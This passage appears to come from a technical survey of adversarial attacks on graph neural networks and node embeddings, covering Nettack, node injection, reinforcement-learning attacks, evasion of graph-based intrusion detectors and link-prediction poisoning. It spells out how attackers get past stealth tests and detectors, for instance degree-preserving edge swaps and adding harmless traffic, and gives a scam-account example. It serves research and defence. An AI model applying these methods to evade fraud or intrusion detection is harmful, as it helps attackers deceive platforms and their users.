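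The effect of per-node limits depends on the total budget. A GCN on Cora-ML had 82.5% accuracy before the attack. With a 10% budget, accuracy fell to 57.4% without the limits and to 59.2% with them, so attackers can do most of this damage without replacing whole neighbourhoods. With a 25% budget, it fell to 38.0% without the limits and to 48.5% with them. Part of that gap could come from the method, since accepting edits one by one can miss a better combination.

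These limits are much stricter than the usual integrity budget. For a paper with one link, the per-node rule allows ⌊1/2⌋ = 0 edits, while the usual budget of d + 2 allows 3. Zero seems too strict for real attackers, since a new user with one friend is probably easy to befriend. Three may be too generous, because that many edits can change which prediction is correct.

The choice of limits also affects adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from simulated attacks. On a small network of karate club members, a flexible model trained against attacks without per-node limits learned to almost ignore the edges. This made it robust to changed edges, but it then made little use of the graph. When the training attacks had per-node limits, the same kind of model kept using the edges.

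### Tests for unnoticeable edits

Image attacks usually limit how far each pixel may change, so that a person can't see the difference. Nobody can inspect a large graph by eye, so Zügner and colleagues added two statistical tests to the rules for Nettack, one for edges and one for features.

The edge test compares the distribution of degrees before and after the attack. In many networks, the share of nodes with degree d is roughly proportional to d^−α, which is a power law. The test ignores nodes below a minimum degree, d_min, and estimates α from the remaining n nodes:

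α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

It does this for the original graph, for the altered graph and for both lists of degrees combined. Each estimate has a log-likelihood ℓ, which measures how well that power law fits the degrees. The test statistic is

Λ = 2(ℓ_original + ℓ_altered − ℓ_combined)

Λ is close to zero when one power law fits both graphs about as well as two separate ones. Nettack may only make edits that keep Λ below 0.004. This looks very strict, because two independent samples from the same power law would give a higher Λ in 95% of cases. Zügner and colleagues chose the threshold reasoning that someone looking for manipulation would rather investigate many clean graphs than miss an altered one.

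But the altered graph isn't an independent sample. Nearly all its degrees are unchanged, so Λ starts at zero and grows slowly as edits are made. Suppose n = 2,000 and the sum in the formula is also 2,000, which gives α = 2. The attacker adds five edges between a target of degree 3 and five nodes of degree 4. The target's term in the sum grows by ln(8/3) = 0.98 and each of the other five by ln(5/4) = 0.22, for a total of about 2.1. With the standard power-law likelihood, Λ is close to (n/2)(2.1/2,000)², or 0.0011. The edits pass the test, although the target now has eight links instead of three, which anyone comparing it before and after would notice.

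For the same edits, Λ is also inversely proportional to the size of the graph. On a graph ten times as large with the same α, it would be about 0.0001.

An attacker can also avoid the test altogether by swapping the ends of two edges. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues point out that replacing edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b leaves every node's degree unchanged, so Λ stays at exactly zero. Each swap takes four edits, so a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 99 swaps. With enough swaps, an attacker could rewire the entire graph.

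The test does block some edits, since Λ rose steadily without it as Nettack made more changes. The attack still succeeded under the test, and Zügner and colleagues concluded that their constraints don't hinder it. They meant this as a strength of the attack, but it also suggests that the constraints offer the target little protection. The test also has a practical problem, because it requires the original degrees, and an investigator who had the original graph could compare the two lists of edges instead.

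The feature test applies to each node separately and is harder to avoid. The attacker may always remove a word from a paper. To add one, the attacker needs a word that has appeared together with the paper's existing words elsewhere. The test builds a network of words, with an edge between any two that occur in the same paper, and considers a random walk that starts at one of the paper's words and takes one step. The probability of arriving at the new word i is

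p(i) = (1/|S|) Σ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ, summed over the words j in S

S is the set of words in the paper, dⱼ is the number of words that have appeared with word j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j have appeared together and 0 otherwise. Nettack may add word i only if p(i) is more than half its highest possible value for that paper.

Suppose a paper contains only "kernel", which has appeared with 10 other words, and "method", which has appeared with 1,000. The highest possible score is (1/10 + 1/1,000)/2 = 0.0505, so the threshold is about 0.025. A word that has appeared with "kernel" but not "method" scores 0.05 and passes. One that has appeared only with "method" scores 0.0005 and fails, because nearly every word has appeared with "method", so the connection means little.

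On Cora-ML, Nettack without the two tests often inserted words such as "david" into neural-network papers, where that word had never occurred. With the tests, it tended to insert words like "probabilistic" and "inference", which already occurred in 25 and 27 of those papers.

### Edits that change the correct answer

An attack should produce a wrong prediction. If an edit changes the correct prediction, the model should change its output too. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues argue that the usual budgets permit many such edits, particularly against low-degree nodes.

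They tested this on synthetic graphs, each with 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were in different classes, which gives about as many edges per node as in Cora. Each node also had features that gave some information about its class, and a parameter K set how much. Because they knew these probabilities, they could compute the most likely class of any node before and after an attack, which is the class the best possible classifier would predict.

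At K = 1, that classifier was right 68.4% of the time using features alone and 91.7% using both features and edges. Connecting test nodes to nodes of the other class changed the most likely class for 9.1% of them with one new edge per node, 46.8% with three, and 99.4% with d + 2, the usual Nettack budget.

The last figure is explained by the balance of neighbours. After d + 2 such additions, a node has at least d + 2 neighbours from the other class and at most d from its own. Each surplus neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, so a surplus of at least two favours the other class by 17.6 to 1 or more. Features as weak as those at K = 1 can seldom outweigh that. With stronger features, fewer answers change. The share that changed was 51.7% at K = 3 and 9.1% at K = 5, where features alone gave 99.3% accuracy.

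Under this definition, a model can also be too robust if it keeps its old prediction after the most likely class has changed. At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the target's degree, this excess robustness accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% against Nettack. The true probabilities are unknown for Cora-ML, so the evidence there is indirect. For papers with a single link, the median prediction survived more than ten edge changes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues suspect that the most stable of these predictions are too robust, but couldn't measure this.

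The objection doesn't invalidate attack research, and those who raised it don't claim that it does. The same permitted sets also contain graphs in which the correct answer stays the same and the model gets it wrong. When the experiment left out graphs whose correct answer had changed, the ranking of models by robustness stayed the same under strong attacks but could change considerably under weak ones.

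"Correct" also means different things in the synthetic graphs and in a real fraud system. In the synthetic graphs, the correct class is the most likely one given the edges in the classifier's input. In a fraud system, an account is fraudulent because of what its owner does, and buying links to honest customers doesn't change that. If such links make even the best possible classifier misclassify the account, the marketplace still loses money. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a model has learned badly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an attacker can profit.

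### What attackers can reach in practice

A budget of five edits doesn't help somebody who can't make any of them. Few attackers can edit a company's database, and node injection, which requires only new accounts, still assumes that the victims accept the links. Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka drop that assumption in LiSA. Their attacker may add a small group of fake nodes with links among themselves, but may not change the original graph or connect anything to it. The fake nodes must also resemble the original ones in features and degrees. The permitted adjacency matrix is

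A′ = [A, 0; 0, B]

where B holds the links among the fake nodes and the zeros rule out links between them and everyone else. The attack works only if the platform's own link recommender suggests a fake node to the victim and the victim accepts. The new link then has to make a second model, a node classifier, misclassify the victim. For the scammer in the earlier example, getting recommended to the teacher was the whole aim, while here it is only the first step.

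A fake node gets recommended if its embedding is similar to the victim's, but it misleads the classifier more easily if the embedding is different. LiSA therefore trains stand-ins for both models and adjusts the fake nodes against both at once. In experiments without the stand-in for the recommender, the fake nodes got no links.

The experiments covered 1,000 victims per graph, attacked one at a time with five fake nodes each. On Cora, at least one fake node got a link to the victim in 52.3% of cases, and the GCN misclassified 48.6% of the victims, up from 18.7% on the clean graph. On PubMed, a citation network of medical papers, the link rate was 82.3%, and misclassification rose from 21.6% to 68.5%. The attack was less effective on a network of products that Amazon customers buy together, where the link rate was 31.0% and misclassification rose from 7.7% to 30.4%.

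Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka obtained these figures by assuming that every victim accepts the recommender's top three suggestions. They also compared LiSA with ordinary node injection and found it about as effective as injection with half of the link requests accepted, and far more effective than injection with 10% accepted. This comparison favours LiSA because only the injected nodes' requests can be refused. People may well accept a suggested friend more often than a stranger's request, but the experiments didn't measure that. The attacker also needs a copy of the original graph, which is a demanding requirement for someone who can't edit any of it.

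JANUS keeps the usual assumption that injected links succeed, and is designed to make the new nodes hard to spot. Its search for an attack penalises fake nodes whose features differ from those of well-connected honest nodes near the target. It also trains a second network to tell altered neighbourhoods from real ones, and penalises the attack when this network succeeds. These penalties discourage conspicuous graphs but don't forbid them, whereas Nettack's tests set fixed limits.

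With one fake node and one edge per target, JANUS raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora from 19.1% to 60.7%, while the best competing attack reached 39.1%. On a network of Amazon products, Zhang, Pei and colleagues ran a standard anomaly detector on the features of the injected nodes. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random fake node as more suspicious than a random real one) was 0.48 for JANUS, no better than guessing, and 0.90 for another attack with its own camouflage. A detector trained on examples of JANUS nodes might do better.

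Surprisingly, the penalties made the attack stronger. On Citeseer, JANUS succeeded against 66.9% of targets with both penalties and 43.2% with neither. Zhang, Pei and colleagues conclude that stealth helps an attack, but that can't be true of the best possible attacks, because restricting which graphs are permitted can't make a better one available. The penalties probably helped the search find good attacks that it would otherwise have missed.

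Intrusion detection places some of the tightest restrictions on an attacker. A detector for a company network can treat each computer as a node and each recorded exchange of traffic, called a flow, as an edge, and classify the edges as harmless or malicious. Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, formalised what an attacker could feasibly do to such a graph. They found the detectors fairly robust to changes in features but susceptible to changes in structure.

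Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, build on that work. Their attacker has taken over one or a few computers inside the network and wants the detector to miss their malicious traffic. The attacker can't touch the equipment that records the flows, the program that builds the graph or the features it computes, and can't see the detector's predictions. Only real traffic can change the graph, so the attacker has three options:

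- send harmless traffic from a compromised computer to random others;
- send malicious traffic from it to random others;
- bring new nodes into the graph, by contacting outside devices or compromising more computers.

Deleting edges isn't among them. Nor does the attacker calculate which edges would do the most damage, as Nettack does.

Adding harmless traffic was still enough to evade detection. On clean data, the detector for a botnet called Menti found all of its malicious flows. After the attacker added between 1 and 20 harmless flows to a test graph of 12,430 flows, the detection rate averaged 2.7%. That average must exclude the test with no added flows, which would have raised it to at least 17%. The objection that the attack changes the correct answer hardly applies here, because a malicious flow remains malicious however much harmless traffic the same computer sends.

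The other two options worked less well. Adding malicious flows often helped the attacker at first, but beyond some number the flows formed a pattern that the detector recognised more easily. Adding nodes had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100.

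## What the attacker knows

An attacker who can add edges still has to choose which ones. In the botnet tests of Galli and colleagues, the intruder knew that the company used a graph-based detector, but not its settings, its features or how it turned traffic into a graph, so he contacted random computers. An employee who had built the detector could calculate the effect of every possible edge before adding any. Most published attacks are designed for an attacker who knows more than the intruder but less than the employee.

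### Seven things an attacker may know

An attacker may know any of the following:

- the graph's structure, which determines which nodes can influence which others;
- the node features, from which the model computes its scores;
- the training labels, which the attacker needs in order to train a similar model;
- the type of model, such as a two-layer GCN, which determines how far the effects of an edit reach;
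- the trained weights, which give the exact scores of a fixed model but lose much of their value in a poisoning attack, because retraining replaces them;
- the defence, such as a filter that deletes suspicious edges;
- the nodes or pairs on which a tester will judge success.

An integrity attacker always knows the last of these because they chose the target. For an availability attacker, knowing it can make a big difference. Cora has about 3.66 million pairs of papers, so a test list of 2,000 pairs covers about 0.05% of them. An attacker who has the list can use the whole budget on those pairs and leave the rest of the network almost untouched. A real attacker has no such list, so a test that provides it will probably overstate the damage to the network as a whole.

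Attackers can also have partial knowledge of the graph. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns attacks that reveal whose records a model was trained on, describes two extremes, an attacker who sees the entire graph and one who sees only node features. Realistic attackers often fall between them, with incomplete or noisy information about which nodes are connected.

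Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and any defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to query the model and see its answers. Grey-box covers everything in between. If an attacker either has or lacks each of the seven items above, 126 of the 128 possible combinations are grey-box. The term could describe an attacker who has the trained model but not its training data, or one who has the data but not the model.

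Papers on graph attacks use the terms "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), a grey-box attacker has the complete graph, the text of every node and the training labels, and lacks only the model. The paper justifies this with citation networks, where anyone can look up papers and their references on Google Scholar while a company keeps its model secret. Galli and colleagues also call their attacker grey-box, although he has no training data and cannot see the detector's predictions. The "strict black-box" attacker in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) knows more than Galli's grey-box attacker, since he has part of the training data and uses it to train a similar model.

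Papers on black-box attacks also differ in what they assume the model returns when queried. *PEANUT* (2026), a node-injection attack, requires the embedding of each node. *Dagger* (2026), a method for copying a model by querying it, lets the attacker see only the predicted class. Two black-box success rates are therefore hard to compare unless both attackers had the same data and saw the same outputs.

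### Attacking a stand-in

An attacker who has data but no access to the model can train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the one under attack (the victim). A poisoning attack then takes four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the available graph, features and labels.
2. Search for edits, within the budget, that make the surrogate give the wrong answer.
3. Make the same edits in the real graph.
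4. Wait for the victim to train on the altered graph.

In an evasion attack, the last step is for the trained victim to process the altered graph.

The surrogate can be much simpler than the victim. For Nettack, Zügner and colleagues took the GCN formula and removed σ, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The two weight matrices then merge into one:

Z′ = softmax(Â² X W)

This surrogate model is quick to train, and the effect of one changed edge on a node's scores is quick to calculate. Its scores differ from the full model's in a real network, but they would be exactly the same in the earlier example of three papers, because none of the numbers there were negative.

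An attack transfers only if the victim responds to the edits much as the surrogate did. For this, both models must combine information from neighbours in similar ways and have learned similar connections between features and classes. The attack also fails if a filter removes the edits before they reach the victim.

An attack can transfer from the surrogate to the victim even if the two models don't agree exactly. The margin is the score of the target's correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction. If the two models' margins on the altered graph differ by at most δ, the victim will be wrong whenever the surrogate's margin is below −δ. An attacker therefore benefits from pushing the surrogate's margin well below zero. Nettack does this by using its whole budget, although about three edits were enough on average to change the surrogate's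 prediction.

Zügner and colleagues tested transfer by training several victim models on graphs altered with this surrogate. On Cora-ML, direct attacks reduced the share of targets classified correctly from 90% to 1% for a GCN and from 84% to 17% for a column network, another model that combines information from neighbours. The edits also worked against DeepWalk embeddings. Transfer was weaker on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs, where the column network's share fell from 92% to 47%.

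Indirect (influencer) attacks transferred less reliably. On PolBlogs, the share of targets classified correctly using DeepWalk rose from 63% to 91% after such an attack. The surrogate was evidently a poor predictor of what DeepWalk would learn.

A defended victim may respond to edits differently from an undefended surrogate. Ngo and colleagues used the same type of surrogate for every victim of a given attack, because a real attacker may not know the victim's architecture. With one edit per target on Cora, Nettack's misclassification rate fell from 29.6% for the fixed GCN to 6.8% for GNNGuard, a defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. These figures don't separate the effect of a poor surrogate from that of a more robust victim. For another attack, PR-BCD, Ngo and colleagues compared a version that used a fixed surrogate with one that optimised its edits directly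 against the defended model, and found only marginal differences. Neither version was designed to get around a particular defence's mechanism, so an attacker who tailored the attack to that mechanism might gain more from knowing it.

### How much of the graph each goal requires

A two-layer GCN with fixed weights uses only nearby nodes to score a target, so an integrity attacker should need only the structure of the graph around the target, some labelled examples showing which features go with which class, and a few suitable nodes to connect to the target. The model applies the same weights across the whole graph, so a reasonably representative sample of the graph may be enough to estimate them.

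An availability attacker needs some idea of how each edit affects nodes across the graph, including nodes whose correct classes the attacker doesn't know. Two early experiments, both on graphs of fewer than 3,000 nodes, give some evidence on whether an availability attack requires more knowledge than an integrity attack.

In one experiment, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of the Cora-ML graph, starting with the target's neighbours and expanding outward until the visible part reached the desired size. They trained the surrogate and chose the edits using this part alone, then copied the edits into the full graph and trained a GCN on it. A direct attack was still effective when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, though it needed more edits than with full knowledge. For an influencer attack, the attacker needed to see 75% of the graph and make more edits than in a direct attack.

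The result for direct attacks fits the argument above, but the experiment's setup favoured the attacker. Ten percent of the graph is 281 papers, which probably included everything within two steps of most targets. An attacker who knew a random 10% would often not know most of the target's neighbours.

The influencer result shows that an integrity goal doesn't always require less knowledge. Zügner and colleagues don't explain the difference between 10% and 75%. One possible reason is that indirect edits change the target's scores less, so smaller errors in the surrogate can make the attack fail.

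The second experiment comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), which introduced Metattack. Zügner and Günnemann gave the attacker all the labelled nodes, 10% of the graph, and added random neighbours until 30% of the nodes were visible. They attacked this part with a budget of 10%, copied the edits into the full graph and trained the victim models.

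On Cora-ML, one variant of the attack raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to about 21% when the attacker could see only part of the graph. With the whole graph visible and a budget of 10%, the variants raised it to between 24.6% and 37.3%. The restricted view seems to have reduced the increase by at least two-fifths, and perhaps by nearly four-fifths. On Citeseer, the increases under the restricted view seem to have been smaller. Part of the reduction may be due to a smaller budget, because it is unclear from the paper whether the 10% refers to the edges of the full graph or only to those the attacker could see.

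Not knowing the hidden labels mattered much less. Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker see the whole graph and compared two versions of Metattack, one that guessed the missing labels with its own model and one that had the true labels. With 5% of edges changed on Cora-ML, the GCN misclassified 24.5% of nodes when the attack used guesses and 21.0% when it used the true labels. On PolBlogs, where the GCN misclassified 6.4% of nodes without an attack, the true labels did more damage, raising the rate to 25.6% compared with 22.5% for guesses.

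Knowing the true labels is also not enough by itself. Zügner and Günnemann tested DICE, which uses every node's true class to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them. With the same 5% budget on Cora-ML, it raised the GCN's misclassification rate only from 16.6% to 18.0%. An availability attacker needs some estimate of errors across the graph, but rough guesses at the labels can be enough if the attacker can see the graph's structure.

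Direct integrity attacks seem to require the least knowledge of the graph, but there is little evidence that integrity and availability attacks generally differ in how much knowledge they need. The two experiments gave attackers access to different parts of the graph and used different measures of success. Both also gave attackers accurate information about the parts they could see, whereas a real attacker's information might include links that no longer exist.

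### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can query the victim model may not need a surrogate. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) presents TIRBA, an evasion attack that learns by trial and error from a node classifier's outputs. The attacker adds one new node with a single edge to the target, so only the new node's features are left to choose.

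The attacker queries the model for the target's class probabilities and aims for the second most likely class, which should be the easiest to reach. TIRBA averages the features of accessible nodes in that class. A neural network combines this average with information about the target's surroundings to produce features for the new node, with some randomness to explore different possibilities.

The attacker then queries the model again with the new node in place. TIRBA calculates a reward from the change in the model's loss:

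r = L(after) − L(before)

The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the class it originally predicted. If that probability falls from 80% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51 and the reward is 0.29, although the prediction hasn't changed yet. A second neural network estimates the expected reward in a given situation, so that the first can learn which choices did better than expected. The process continues until the prediction changes or the budget runs out.

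These are the misclassification rates for a GCN, with one injected node and one edge per target:

| Graph | No attack | Random injection | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 31.6% | 37.0% | 74.0% |
| Cora-ML | 21.5% | 22.8% | 58.9% |
| PubMed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 88.8% |

The rates include nodes that the model misclassified before the attack. On Cora, if those nodes stayed misclassified, TIRBA caused errors on about 55% of the nodes the model had classified correctly. The highest rate was 94.0%, against a graph attention network (a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour) on PubMed. But PubMed is easy to attack, since random injection alone caused errors on more than 60% of nodes. The results on Cora and Cora-ML are better evidence that TIRBA's learning helps.

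Lan and Yuan write that the attacker can query the model only "a limited number of times", but they don't report how many queries the attack used. This is a serious omission because that number largely determines whether the attack is practical. On a social network, each trial might require changing a fake account's profile and waiting for the platform to update its predictions. If the platform updates once a day, 1,000 trials would take almost three years with a single account. The attacker is black-box but well informed, because it also needs information about the target's surroundings and the features of other nodes.

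The attacker needs to see probabilities to compute the reward. If the model returned only the predicted class, the attacker couldn't tell that the original class's probability had fallen from 80% to 60%, and would get no feedback until an attempt succeeded. *Dagger* suggests using queries to train a surrogate in this situation, then attacking the surrogate. Its attacker has a budget of 5% of the victim's training graph, about 135 nodes for a graph the size of Cora. Galli's intruder can't use either approach because he never sees the detector's predictions.

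### Should a tester assume a knowledgeable attacker?

Zügner and colleagues assumed by default that the attacker knows the full graph, because they wanted to study the worst case. An attacker who knows more can still do anything a less informed attacker can, as *Beyond Homophily* (2026) points out when comparing white-box and black-box attacks that reconstruct a private graph. So if no attack succeeds with full knowledge and a budget of five edits, none will succeed with less knowledge and the same budget. A test against a poorly informed attacker offers no comparable assurance, and such an attacker can learn more by querying the model, as in *Dagger*, or by bribing an employee.

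Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against relatively weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke them. In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore consider two attackers for their defence, which uses a trained detector to find and delete suspicious edges. One attacker sees the graph and labels, while the other also knows every detail of the defence, including the detector, and can mount an adaptive attack designed to overcome it.

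The worst-case argument applies to the best possible attack, which nobody knows how to find on a large graph. On Cora-ML, Metattack did less damage with the true labels than with guessed ones, even though an attacker who has the true labels could ignore them and guess. A white-box test that searches poorly for attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

The main objection to white-box testing is that it exaggerates the practical risk. Ngo and colleagues call full access "often unrealistic" and use a grey-box attacker as a compromise. Even knowing the full graph is a strong assumption outside citation networks. A marketplace's payment records are private, and few fraudsters know which accounts it has already labelled as fraudulent. Stronger defences can also reduce accuracy, as Vassilev and colleagues note of adversarial training and randomised smoothing (which tests predictions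 under added noise). A marketplace that uses such a defence against an unrealistically well-informed attacker may therefore miss more ordinary fraud.

This objection is right about risk estimates, but it doesn't justify calling a defence secure after testing it only against poorly informed attackers. Full-knowledge tests probably exaggerate the risk a lot for influencer attacks, which needed knowledge of 75% of the graph, and for availability attacks, which did much less damage when the attacker saw only part of the graph. They probably exaggerate it less for direct attacks on a single node, which worked with knowledge of 10%.

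Attackers need little knowledge of some systems to evade them. In Galli's work, the attacker knew almost nothing about the botnet detector and chose contacts at random, yet nearly all of the malicious traffic escaped detection.

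## Attacking link prediction with either goal: a direct comparison

Besides their goals, published integrity and availability attacks usually differ in the attacker's budget and knowledge, and often in the model attacked. Sun and colleagues (2018) avoided most of these differences by using the same algorithm against the same two embedding methods, DeepWalk and LINE, for both goals and changing only the quantity it minimises. Their attacker knows the whole graph and the embedding method, and poisons the graph by either adding or deleting edges.

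### DeepWalk and LINE as matrix factorisation

To choose edges, the attacker has to calculate how each one affects the learned vectors. This is difficult for DeepWalk because it trains on a random sample of walks, and no smooth formula connects an edge to that sample. *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (Qiu, Dong and colleagues, 2017) shows that DeepWalk and LINE both approximately factorise a matrix, Z, which anyone with the graph can compute directly from A. Sun and colleagues use this result to get around the difficulty.

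Both methods learn two vectors for each node: Xᵢ represents the node itself, and Yᵢ represents it as a neighbour of other nodes. Training pushes the inner product Xᵢ · Yⱼ up if i and j have a link, and down for pairs drawn at random. In LINE, the part of the training objective that concerns one pair is

Aᵢⱼ log g(z) + b (dᵢdⱼ / vol) log g(−z), where z = Xᵢ · Yⱼ

Here g(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), b is the number of random pairs drawn for each real link, dᵢ is the degree of node i, and vol is the sum of all degrees. The first term rewards a high z for linked nodes, while the second rewards a low z for all pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of z:

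Zᵢⱼ = log(vol · Aᵢⱼ / (b dᵢdⱼ))

LINE therefore looks for vectors whose products come as close as possible to these values. A link's value is higher when its two nodes have few other links. On a graph with 5,278 edges, vol is 10,556. With b = 5, a link between nodes of degree 2 and 3 has a value of log(10,556/30), or 5.9, while a link between nodes of degree 20 and 30 has a value of 1.3.

DeepWalk also takes longer routes into account. Let (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ be the probability that a random walk from i arrives at j after r steps. DeepWalk's matrix uses the average of this probability over 1 to T steps:

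Zᵢⱼ = log((vol / (b dⱼ)) · (1/T) Σ (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ), summed over r = 1, …, T

With T = 1, this is the same as LINE's matrix. With a larger T, a node's row in Z also has entries for friends of friends and more distant nodes.

For this result, Qiu and colleagues assume infinitely long walks on a connected graph, and vectors with enough dimensions for each product to take its best value independently of the others. Sun and colleagues used vectors with 128 dimensions for graphs of 2,000 to 4,000 nodes, so the factorisation only approximates what the two methods learn.

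### From a loss to a list of edges

The attacker first writes the goal as a loss, L, which is a number that falls as the attack improves. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Let every entry of A take any value from 0 to 1, as if edges could have different strengths.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which L changes with each entry.
3. Move every entry a small step in the direction that lowers L, and reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
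4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Round the result to whole edges. To add 100 edges, take the 100 unlinked pairs whose entries ended up closest to 1. To delete 100, take the 100 existing edges whose entries ended up closest to 0.

Step 3 is called projected gradient descent. It replaces A with Proj(A − s∇L), where s is the step size and Proj resets the values.

The gradient in step 2 follows a chain from A to Z, from Z to X and from X to L. The link from Z to X is the hard one because X is the outcome of training. But when training has finished, each Xᵢ is the best fit to row i of Z, so it satisfies an optimality condition:

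Σ (Zᵢⱼ − Xᵢ · Yⱼ) Yⱼ = 0, summed over the nodes j that have an entry in row i

This is the same condition as in least-squares regression. With the Y vectors held fixed, it gives

∂Xᵢ/∂Zᵢⱼ = (Σ YₖYₖᵀ)⁻¹ Yⱼ, summed over the same nodes, here called k

Suppose the vectors have one dimension, and row i has two entries, 2 and 3, for nodes whose Y values are 1 and 2. The best fit is Xᵢ = (2 × 1 + 3 × 2)/(1² + 2²) = 1.6. According to the formula, Xᵢ changes by 2/5 of any change in the second entry. If that entry rises from 3 to 3.1, Xᵢ should rise by 0.04 to 1.64, and refitting gives the same value. The attacker can therefore predict the effect of a small change without retraining the model.

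Li and colleagues had used the same technique in their 2016 attack on recommender systems, where fake users could give fractional ratings, so the attacker didn't need to round them to 0 or 1. On a graph, rounding can undo part of the optimisation, because an entry of 0.4 becomes a full edge if it is among the highest. Sun and colleagues round once, at the end, and mention that rounding every few steps would lose less but might take more iterations.

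Missing edges also need special treatment. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so an unlinked pair has no entry in LINE's matrix and its gradient is zero, which means the algorithm could never add an edge there. Sun and colleagues therefore start unlinked pairs at 0.001. For LINE, the pair's value in Z is then 6.9 lower than it would be for a full edge.

The calculation treats the Y vectors, the degrees and vol as constant when an edge changes, although a second link doubles the degree of a node that had one. This approximation affects which edges the algorithm picks but not the accuracy of the reported damage, because the tests measure scores on embeddings learned from the altered graph. A more exact calculation might find stronger attacks.

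### One pair or a whole test set

The score of a pair is Xᵢ · Xⱼ, which is entry (i, j) of the matrix XXᵀ. These are the losses for the two goals:

- integrity, to raise the target pair's score: L = −Xᵢ · Xⱼ
- integrity, to lower it: L = Xᵢ · Xⱼ
- availability: L = Σ Xᵢ · Xⱼ over the true test pairs − Σ Xᵢ · Xⱼ over the false test pairs

Each step lowers L, so an attacker who wants to raise a score has to put a minus sign in front of the score in the loss. Sun and colleagues write the integrity loss as ±[XXᵀ]ᵢⱼ and say that the sign depends on whether the attacker wants to "increase or decrease" the score. Anyone who reads this as plus for "increase" and minus for "decrease" will get the attack backwards. The availability loss has the right signs, because lowering it lowers the scores of true pairs and raises those of false pairs.

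The availability loss is a sum of integrity losses. If the test set consisted of one false pair, the availability loss would equal the integrity loss for raising that pair's score. The availability attacker in this study is in effect an integrity attacker with hundreds of target pairs and a single budget for all of them.

The loss is also a stand-in for average precision (AP), which depends on the order of the pairs and so has no useful gradient. Suppose two true pairs score 0.9 and 0.5, and two false pairs score 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, and AP is 1. One edit lowers the best true pair from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss drops to 0.6, but the order and AP stay the same. Another edit raises a false pair from 0.4 to 0.55. The loss drops only to 0.75, but this pair now ranks above a true one and AP falls to 0.83. The algorithm would choose the first edit even though the second does more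 damage.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, avoid this mismatch. Their link-prediction attack estimates the embedding after each possible edit, computes AP from it, and picks the edits that give the lowest AP. Because it evaluates each edit separately, it can miss edits that work well only in combination. They call the attack "targeted" because it is aimed at a chosen set of pairs, but it lowers AP over that whole set, as an availability attack does.

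### Changing the score of one pair

For each integrity setting, Sun and colleagues attacked 32 target pairs and averaged the change in score. They picked unlinked pairs when the attacker wanted to raise the score, and pairs with a real but hidden link when the attacker wanted to lower it. Direct attacks could edit only edges at the pair's two nodes, and indirect attacks could edit only edges elsewhere. As usual, neither could edit the target pair itself. The graphs were Cora, Citeseer and a Facebook network of 4,039 users.

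The optimised attack raised scores far more than random edits did when it could add edges directly, but a simple heuristic based on personalised PageRank did about as well. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting from chosen nodes, here the target pair. The attacker links both target nodes to the highest-ranked nodes in order. This requires no gradients or knowledge of the victim's embedding method.

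The heuristic works because it gives the two nodes common neighbours. The optimised attack followed a similar pattern, mostly linking i to j's neighbours and j to i's neighbours. To see why this raises the score, suppose the retired teacher's only friends are Ann and Bob, and the scam account's only friends are Carl and Dina. A simple measure of similarity is

c / √(dᵢdⱼ)

where c is the number of friends the two accounts share. This is the cosine between their rows in A. It starts at 0. If the scam account befriends Ann, it rises to 1/√(2 × 3), or 0.41. If the scam account also befriends Bob, it rises to 2/√(2 × 4), or 0.71. Dropping Carl and Dina would bring it to 1, since both accounts would then have exactly the same friends. The teacher has done nothing, and the scammer has needed only Ann and Bob to accept a request.

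Embeddings respond in much the same way. Two nodes with the same neighbours have entries in the same columns of their rows in Z, so the vectors that best fit those rows are similar. But the embedding also has to fit every other node, so actual scores rise less predictably than in the example.

In indirect attacks on DeepWalk, the algorithm tended to link neighbours of i with neighbours of j. An edge between Ann and Carl doesn't change the friends of the teacher or the scam account, but it lets a two-step walk from the teacher reach Carl and one from the scam account reach Ann. Suppose the four friends have no other links, and for each of the two accounts we average the one-step and two-step probabilities of arriving at each node. Adding the edge raises the cosine between the two sets of averages from 0 to 0.22. With LINE and the shortcuts described above, the gradient for such an edge is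 zero, which is probably why Sun and colleagues report indirect attacks only for DeepWalk.

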